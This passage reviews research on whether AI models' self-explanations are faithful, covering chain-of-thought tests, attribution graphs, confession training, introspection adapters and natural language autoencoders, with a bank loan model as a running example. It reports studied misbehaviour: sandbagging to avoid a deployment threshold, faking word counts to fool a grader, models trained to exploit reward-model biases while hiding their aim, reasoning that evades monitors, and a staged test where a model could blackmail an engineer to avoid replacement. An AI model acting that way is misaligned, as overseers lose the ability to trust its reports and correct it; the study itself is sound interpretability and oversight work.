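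Lanham and colleagues mention a stricter design, in which the language model writes a program and an ordinary interpreter runs it. The program is then certain to have produced the answer, and people can check it line by line. The researchers caution that some of the problems with reasoning may remain. A model could write a rule about income because it had seen the postcode, although anyone could then test the rule on other applicants.

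Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, instead have an agent check and repair its reasoning before it acts. They call a step unfaithful if the evidence available to the agent does not support it well enough, and measure

U = (number of steps with too little support) / (total number of steps)

The agent looks for problems such as missing assumptions, contradictions and circular arguments, and rewrites only the faulty steps. With one small Llama model, this raised the share of exactly correct answers on the HotpotQA test from 38.3% with ordinary chain of thought to 43.7%. These checks can keep an agent from acting on bad reasoning. But "faithful" here means supported by evidence, so the reason "the applicant's income is low" would pass if the application confirmed it, even if the decision was actually based on the postcode.

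### Tasks that need written reasoning

The best case for keeping chain of thought as a log is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps. METR, which evaluates AI models, made this case in August 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI evaluated a related property, monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing.

A more capable model can answer more questions without writing anything down, so its reasoning has less influence on the result. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this argument. Reasoning improved accuracy most on algebra, where edits to the reasoning also changed the most answers. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models depended less on their reasoning when the sums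 were easier.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found similar trends in other model families, but they doubt that the measure captures faithfulness. It counts how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Some weak models gave the same answer because they favoured a particular letter. When the researchers adjusted for this bias, the measure closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74). The measure probably shows whether a model needed its written reasoning to reach its answer, but a model that does not need to write out a calculation may still describe it correctly.

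Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, varied how much a model knows while keeping the questions the same. They tested four small models in eight languages, from English, which has abundant training text, to Yoruba, which has very little. They then changed one word of the reasoning to its opposite and measured whether the model became less confident in its original answer. On questions that mainly require knowledge, confidence fell for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. A model that cannot recall a fact seems to rely more on its written reasoning.

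Language made much less difference on mathematics and logic questions, as expected if models have to work out the answer in any language. The results only partly support the hypothesis, because differences in the models' confidence did not explain why the pattern was different for knowledge questions. The models also produced usable answers to only 35% of the questions in Yoruba, compared with 97% in English.

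Han and colleagues found that faithfulness was lowest in programming (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest in legal questions (70.2%), which complicates the argument. They suggest that a model must correct a mathematical error for the solution to work, and often does so without writing the correction down, while a legal argument can remain consistent from a flawed starting point. A hard problem may therefore force a model to write out its steps but not to report every change of direction.

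The need for written steps is most reassuring about a logged rationale when an agent plans a long task or works through a difficult calculation. Many logged actions are much simpler. A capable model may need no written reasoning to refuse a loan or choose between two databases, and in such cases the text influences the action least.

### How training affects the reasoning

If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, a model can learn to write such reasoning without changing how it acts. Similarly, a model penalised for reasoning that a monitor flags may stop writing the incriminating text but continue the behaviour. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models behaved harmfully while their reasoning looked harmless.

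Developers can reduce this pressure by hiding the reasoning from the systems that grade a model during training. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not see the chain of thought, but that monitorability had still fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Direct rewards for good-looking reasoning therefore probably did not cause the decline. It may have happened because a more capable model needs fewer written steps, or because training that rewards only the result does not reward keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer.

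Han and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation in two families of small models. They compared versions trained only on worked examples with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct answers and the right format. Adding reinforcement learning reduced the share of faithful cases from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B. A version of MiMo trained only with reinforcement learning scored 58.7%, so the effect seems to depend on how developers combine the two kinds of training. The researchers also applied a common reward formula for reasoning steps to four other models. Inconsistent reasoning received a slightly higher average reward (0.67) than consistent reasoning (0.63).

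These figures come from models far smaller than GPT-6 Astra and do not explain its decline. But they suggest that an organisation should repeat its tests whenever the developer updates the model, even if the reasoning reads the same.

Khanzadeh proposes using φ as a reward to train models to base their answers on their reasoning. But φ is highest when the answer changes after someone inserts a false step into the reasoning, so this reward would also discourage a model from correcting the error. A loan model whose reasoning contained the altered income of £90,000 would receive a higher reward for approving the loan than for checking the figure against the application.

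## Self-reports compared with causes known to researchers

Hint tests and edits to the written reasoning each check only part of a self-explanation. To check all of it, researchers need to know independently what produced the action. They can learn this by tracing the computation or by training a chosen cause into the model. They can also ask a model about misbehaviour they have already verified.

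### Tracing how a model adds two numbers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, produced individual answers. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network that approximately reproduces its activity with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

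An attribution graph shows how these features influenced one another and the answer on one prompt. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes the full method.

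For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One made a rough estimate, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other used only the last digits. The model had in effect memorised that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. It answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to that method.

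Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model acquired the two abilities. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people presumably carry the 1, but it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until its answers were correct. This process does not require the model's explanation to describe the method it uses to add.

The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the 5. A test based on prediction would also miss the error, because carrying the 1 always gives the correct sum, and a reader who believed the explanation would therefore predict the model's answer whenever the model added correctly. But if the rough estimate came out near 102, the model would probably answer 105, and an explanation about carrying would not help an engineer find the fault.

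In another example, the stated reason matched the trace. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain on the right side of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph contained preeclampsia features, activated mainly by the pregnancy and the high blood pressure, although the prompt did not mention preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

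Both cases fit Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people's explanations are right when the real cause is the obvious one. The model went from symptoms to diagnosis in the way medical textbooks describe, but it did not reach 95 by the method taught in school.

Attribution graphs aren't yet practical for routinely checking logs. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The graphs also leave some of the computation unexplained. The examples show that a self-explanation can be right or wrong about the mechanism, but they can't be used to estimate how often each happens.

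### Planting the decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided the need for tracing by training in the causes themselves. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between two condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The agent chose the option o with the higher score:

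score(o) = Σ wᵢ · oᵢ, summed over the five attributes

Here wᵢ is the weight on attribute i, and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, adjusted to a common scale. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent. The training examples did not include the weights.

The researchers then had each model make new choices on behalf of the agents and estimated the weights it used. These correlated strongly with the intended weights (r = 0.84 and 0.87), so the models had largely adopted them. In separate conversations that included none of these choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models could not have guessed the answer from common sense, because an agent was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

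The researchers also trained the models to report the correct weights for half the agents and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested reports about 100 new agents whose preferences nobody had planted. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and those the models used.

| Reports tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked about weights planted in its trained copy | 0.10 | −0.01 |
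| Planted weights, before practice | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Unplanted weights, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Unplanted weights, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

This is strong evidence that a model can report something true about its decisions that it could not have guessed. The best result Plunkett and colleagues found in research on people was about 0.80. But a correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and even at 0.74 they account for only 55%. A bank could get a broadly accurate list of factors from such a model and still be misled about the postcode.

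To give a reason for a particular action, a log entry would also have to combine the weights with the details of the case. Attribute i contributes wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) to choosing option a over option b, so even a heavily weighted attribute plays no part when the options are equal on it.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on an agent's choices may also have taught the models to describe that agent's preferences without inspecting any decision as it happened. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the experiment with strong controls but stress the same possibility. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable. It cites work in which models could report a taste for risk even when researchers had instilled it only by adding a learned list of numbers to their activations. It takes this as a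 sign that such reports come partly from the model's internal state.

The distinction matters for a log of individual actions because stored knowledge describes what a model usually does. If a note in one file led a loan model to depart from its usual policy, a report based on stored knowledge would give the usual reason instead of the note.

More direct tests of self-observation have had mixed results. In earlier work at Anthropic, Claude models sometimes detected when researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four models with published weights often reported an insertion in this condition too, even when the instructions explained the difference between insertion and prompting. The models seem to have detected something unusual without being able to identify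 its source, and a rationale has to identify the source.

### Training a model on experiments about itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, experimented on a model to find causes of its behavior, then trained a copy of it to state the results. For some of the training examples, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to an exam question and recorded whether removing it changed the model's answer. The copy learned to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

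In other examples, the researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict the effect. For comparison, they trained a model from another family, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same experiments. The table shows how often each explainer predicted the whole result correctly for Qwen3-8B.

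| Explainer | Replaced activations | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, but it changed in about half. Training corrected much of this underestimate. Qwen also beat Llama by 25 percentage points on hints, a far larger advantage than the few points Mayne and colleagues found for untrained self-explanations.

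A copy of a model may have this advantage because it can, in effect, answer the question with and without the hint and compare the results. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier experiment, in which models predicted their own answers better than other models could. They do not count such simulation as introspection in the strict sense. Simulation would still be useful in a log, because if a model correctly reports that its answer would have been different without the hint, it has identified a cause, however it reached that conclusion.

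Li and colleagues also trained models to describe which inputs activate a given feature, this time in Llama-3.1-8B. A judge compared the descriptions with existing labels and scored them out of 100:

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B's features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B | 77.0 |
| Its version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
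| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activations with the smaller model's | 74.1 |

Close relatives of the model under study did as well as the model itself. A much larger model did worse until the researchers matched its internal representations to those of the model under study. For this task, similarity to that model seems to matter more than being the same model or being more capable.

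The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained only the explainer. A rationale layer built this way would use one copy of the model to act and another to explain, and updating the first might make the second's explanations inaccurate. The explainer learns from experimental results and labels that can contain errors. Li and colleagues advise that in high-stakes settings such explanations "must always be validated" by more rigorous methods.

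### Confessions about known misbehaviour

Researchers can sometimes tell what a model did wrong without knowing how it reached its decision. For example, if a model is asked for a 12-word sentence and writes 11 words, they can find the error by counting. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to report such failures.

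After answering, the model receives a request for a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, one reward depends on the quality of the answer, and a separate reward depends only on the honesty of the confession. The confession reward never affects the answer reward, so a model that has cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gains more by admitting it.

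In one test, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could mislead a grader that did not count the words. The opening sentence had 11 words. The model wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

In OpenAI's tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

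The judge that scores confessions does not know in advance whether a violation occurred, so a model might learn to deceive it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training favours the trick. Even if lying would fool the confession judge half the time, an honest confession gets more reward on average as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. That should be easy when the model can point to the line of code where it cheated.

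An experiment supports this argument. The researchers used the same judge, which was bad at counting words, for both rewards. During training, the model got better at tricking the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed to comply.

Confessions were less successful at identifying reasons. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), the model was warned that OpenAI would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Training appeared to make the confessions worse on this test. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found that in most of them the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to avoid the threshold. They call these cases borderline, but they would be clear failures for a rationale layer because the log would record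 the action without the motive.

Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, a second AI system that had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with a confession than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. The researchers point out that these tests did not suit a method designed to report wrongdoing, and that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about while leaving out problems nobody thought to ask about.

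The argument for honesty is also weaker when the report concerns a hidden cause. A judge can count the words in a sentence to confirm a model's report that the length is wrong, but nothing in the transcript would prove that the model refused a loan because of the postcode, so a plausible false reason might be rewarded just as much as the true one.

According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. This suggests that most were not deliberate deception, but a model also cannot confess to an influence on its decision that it does not recognise.

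Confession training changes the same weights the model uses to write its answers, so it could affect how the model behaves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't change that answer.

### Causes that nobody planted

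A planted cause is usually distinct and recent, and researchers can describe it. A cause that arises in ordinary training may be mixed up with many others, and researchers may have no description of it to use for training or checking reports. Plunkett and colleagues have the most encouraging evidence that reporting skills carry over from planted causes to unplanted ones. In GPT-4o, practice at reporting planted weights raised the correlation between reported and actual unplanted weights from 0.46 to 0.71. But unplanted preferences are not random, so common sense may account for part of that accuracy. The new agents also faced the same kind of two-option choice as the old ones.

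In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained self-reporting carries over to more varied behaviour. They gave each of hundreds of copies of a model a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks, and trained one adapter to make each copy describe its habit. They then attached the adapter to models that other researchers had built with different training methods. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide concerning behaviour, an AI investigator allowed ten guesses per attempt identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts with the adapter and in 53% with the next-best tool.

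One of the other models had learned dozens of habits that exploit a reward model's biases, all serving a single hidden aim. Its self-reports included 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but never mentioned the aim. An investigator reading these reports would learn a good deal about the model's behavior but very little about the reason for it.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter could report a habit that was already in the model before they began making copies. They tried two habits, which the model described in 22% and 26% of its answers when they were introduced after the adapter was trained. When the habits had been there from the start, the rates fell to 8% and 10%, compared with 0% without an adapter. Researchers had planted these older habits too.

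Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied models closer to those produced by ordinary training. They collected 213 modified versions of two models that people had uploaded to a public website. Training a model further for an ordinary purpose, such as customer support, can unintentionally make it more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers measured such changes by giving 1,523 test prompts to the modified and original versions. They then trained adapters to make a model report whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud.

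The next table shows how often the reports were correct for modified versions that were not used to train the adapters. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma3-12B, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
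| Classifier that reads activations | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| The researchers' new adapter | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

Models asked without an adapter did worse than guessing. The new adapter did much better, but its advantage over always giving the most common answer was modest, and for Gemma it almost disappeared in new categories. The adapters compare better with that constant answer when the three possible answers count equally, because a constant answer can be right about only one of them. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that, given the classifier's results, the adapters have no clear practical advantage on this task, although only the adapters can describe a change in words.

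*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found moderate transfer between the parts of a model that report signals inserted by an experimenter and the parts that report signals the model produces itself. This gives some reason to expect that training a model to report planted causes will help it report other causes, but not that its reports will be equally accurate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence that models have special access to their own states "mixed".

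The bank's engineers could try this approach on a language model that decides loans by training copies to rely on known factors, training an adapter to report those factors, and attaching it to the original model. If the adapter's reports mentioned the postcode, the engineers could test that lead by changing postcodes in the applications. If the reports didn't mention it, the engineers still could not rule it out, because Shenoy and colleagues' adapters seldom reported a habit that was there from the start. Asking many times would produce more leads, but some would be false. One of those adapters reported sandbagging in 15.8% of answers from models that had other faults but did not sandbag.

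## Layers that translate a model's internal activity into text

A self-report depends on what a model can and will write about itself. A verbalizer avoids this dependence by generating text from the model's activations. Because the verbalizer is itself a language model, a rationale layer built on one has white-box access to the model it describes but uses a black box to generate the description.

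### The first verbalizers

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, can use the model under study to put its own activations into words, without any training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An engineer runs the model on a text and copies the activation at the last token (a word or part of a word). She then runs the model on a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", replaces one of its activations with the copied one, and lets the model finish the sentence. If the text was about the Eiffel Tower and the model writes "Paris", the activation may have contained the city, or it may have contained only the tower and the model may have supplied the city while finishing the sentence.

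LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains the verbalizer to answer questions. The training activations come from conversations that open with an instruction fixing some property of the reply, for example that it must involve quantum mechanics, so the researchers know the right answers to questions about that property. Activation oracles, which followed in 2025, answer any question about an activation. They are first trained on a more general task, such as reproducing the words that came just before the activation.

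Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that these methods can only learn from examples where researchers already know what an activation contains. The question can also influence the answer. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it made up a story about memorable brand names.

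### How a natural language autoencoder works

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, learns to describe a model's activations in text without being given correct descriptions. It uses three copies of a language model. The target is the model whose activations the researchers want to read, and it stays unchanged. The activation verbalizer turns one activation into a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. If it succeeds, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

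The verbalizer's prompt asks it to describe a list of numbers, and the researchers insert the activation into that prompt in place of a word. They cut the reconstructor off at the layer the activation came from. A final calculation then converts the reconstructor's internal state at the end of the text into an estimate of the original activation.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give it a warm start by training it on summaries. They cut texts off at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the target's activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The verbalizer is thus first trained on Claude's guesses about what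 the activations contain, which are based on the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each activation h, the verbalizer V writes one or more explanations, and the reconstructor R turns each of them back into an activation. The closer the copy is to the original, the more reward the verbalizer receives. The reconstructor trains at the same time to make its copies more accurate. Together they reduce

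error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where ‖…‖² is the squared distance between the original and the copy. A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the way it wrote after the warm start, which helps to keep the text readable.

The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − error / variance

The variance is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean of all activations. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means it rebuilds every activation perfectly. FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. At 0.7, the text captures 70% of the variation between activations.

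An NLA takes a lot of compute to run as well as to train. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a complete record of a 1,000-token response would be about 500,000 tokens long. A rationale layer would therefore have to choose a few activations to log.

### Leads that other evidence confirmed

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this plan influenced the rhyme, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting activations to Claude's own activation at that point. "Mouse" and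 "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked in about half the attempts, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited explanation could affect Claude only through the numbers reconstructed from it, so the result is good evidence that the text captured something Claude used. It does not confirm each line of the explanation, because the researchers changed every mention of the rabbit at once, and the explanations also quoted lines that were not in the prompt. The edit may also have worked partly by making the word "mouse" more likely in general.

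In another case, the user gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA, Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool, then went back to it. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, which trace influences inside a model, also indicated that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's result.

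An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The NLA's explanations referred to a Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The explanations led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They confirmed this by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

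### Suspicions and aims that the model does not state

A verbalizer could be most useful to a rationale layer when the model's own text omits something important. Anthropic tests its models in staged situations, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one run of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned suspecting a test, but the NLA's explanations described the situation as a constructed scenario.

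To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any token's explanation referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions in programming, in which Claude never mentioned suspecting a test. The rate was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations.

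Nobody can compare these rates with what the model believed, so the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the rates moved as expected. The rates fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, and rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested. This is reasonable evidence that the measure tracks something real, but a single explanation can still mislead. For example, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 internal programming conversations, but both were about designing tests, so "evaluation" was the topic rather than a suspicion that the conversation was itself a test.

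The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model's own text showed awareness in more responses than the measure detected, partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from responses that ran to thousands. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text so that each explanation covered more of it. Averaging helped reveal when Qwen3-8B had made up a result after a tool failed, because the signs were present throughout the invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mostly in a single activation. So a log based on only some of a model's activations cannot establish that a reason was absent.

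Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help find a hidden aim. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on a made-up research paper about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because the paper claimed that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. An AI auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

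Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3% with other tools. Here the NLA identified a motive, which Shenoy and colleagues' adapter never did for a similar model. But the NLA did not help the auditor find significantly more of the odd habits, and explanations from an NLA that read a later layer did not mention reward models. When the auditor could search only the data that contained the made-up paper, it usually found the paper that way, and the NLA did not help.

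### False claims about the input

NLA explanations often contain invented details. When the input was about Korean historical records, one explanation falsely stated that the text named a particular chronicle. These errors were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions became more accurate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026), who host public NLAs for two open models, call confabulation "a significant shortcoming" and ask other researchers for tests that are hard to game.

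An explanation's statements about the general theme of a text are more often right than its names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this difference too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. They advise reading the explanations for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

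They could study these patterns only because they could compare the claims with the input text. Suppose the bank's layer logs "The applicant drives a forklift. The model doubts that the employer exists." A loan officer can check the first sentence against the application, but no document will confirm or refute the second. If the first turns out to be invented, the officer has little reason to believe the second.

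Bazzani and Mossing made explanations more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. The judging model compared each explanation with the text and its likely continuations. It was instructed not to score claims about the inner state of the model being explained, because it could not check them. The reward therefore improves statements that a loan officer could check anyway, but does not directly affect those that would explain the decision.

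### Whether the verbalizer adds anything to the input

A verbalizer's statement may be correct yet provide no information about the model. Activations contain much of the input, so a verbalizer could recover the input, produce a sensible answer from its own training, and output that as a description of the model. Li and colleagues call information privileged if an investigator can get it from a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They tested whether the earlier verbalizers provide privileged information.

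Previous researchers had tested verbalizers on facts such as a country's currency or the sport an athlete plays. Li and colleagues repeated these tests and added a comparison in which they gave the same language model the input text and the question, but no activations. The scores below are the average share of correct answers across six kinds of fact.

| Model | Input text only | Verbalizer trained with LatentQA | Patchscopes |
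|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral (8 billion parameters) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Access to the activations gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama 3's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama 3 answer the questions from the reconstructed text. That copy also averaged 0.64. These results show that the old tests could not have detected whether the verbalizers ignored what the target had learned, but they don't prove that the verbalizers did so.

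A better test requires facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues wrote biographies of fictional people and trained the target on them. In the first version, each person's tastes and country matched what the name would suggest, and the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled these details among the people, and accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers fitted the unshuffled details better than the ones the target had learned, so they were largely guesses based on the names. In the third version, both the people and the details were pure fantasy. The target had learned them, but neither kind of verbalizer got any answers right.

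In the reverse test, the researchers taught fantasy facts to the verbalizer and gave it activations from a Llama 3 model that had never learned them. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but this one gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the kind of fact. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had few possible answers. The rest must have come from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

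A loan log could fail in the same way. A verbalizer that detects a loan application and a refusal can write "missed payments" because it has learned that banks refuse people for missed payments. The layer would have full access to the model's internals and still give a merely plausible reason, much like those Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, and later results for NLAs are more encouraging. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. They gave it either the text or NLA explanations of its own activations on that text. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations, so the NLA brought out information that Qwen did not report when it read the text. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better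 from the text alone, which suggests that a capable reader often would not need the NLA for this purpose.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and ran the difference through an NLA, which recovered the word for most of the models. The word was information that only the trained model had, so this comes close to the kind of test Li and colleagues asked for.

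### What a good reconstruction proves

NLA training rewards explanations from which the activation can be accurately reconstructed. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score measures only whether a text contains enough information to identify the activation. On their account, a text can score well without being a true description of the activation.

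*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a public NLA for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, using the NLA's own reconstructor to score how well each of two explanations fitted an activation. The original explanation scored higher than one written for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative differed from the original in a single claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the original scored higher only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with chance given the standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

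Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited 1,517 specific claims by an NLA for the same model. For each claim c in an explanation z, a language model changed only that claim to a false alternative, and Dingeto measured how much the reconstruction suffered:

grounding(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

The reconstruction score r runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered r by more than 0.05. The explanations as a whole scored 0.84, but only about 2% of the claims (about 32 of 1,517) were grounded. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%.

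Paraphrasing the explanations lowered the score only to 0.75, while blanking out the words that carried their content lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor therefore relied on the general meaning and hardly at all on the details. Many of the details were probably never in the activation, since separate classifiers recovered specific facts from it only about a third as accurately as the general topic.

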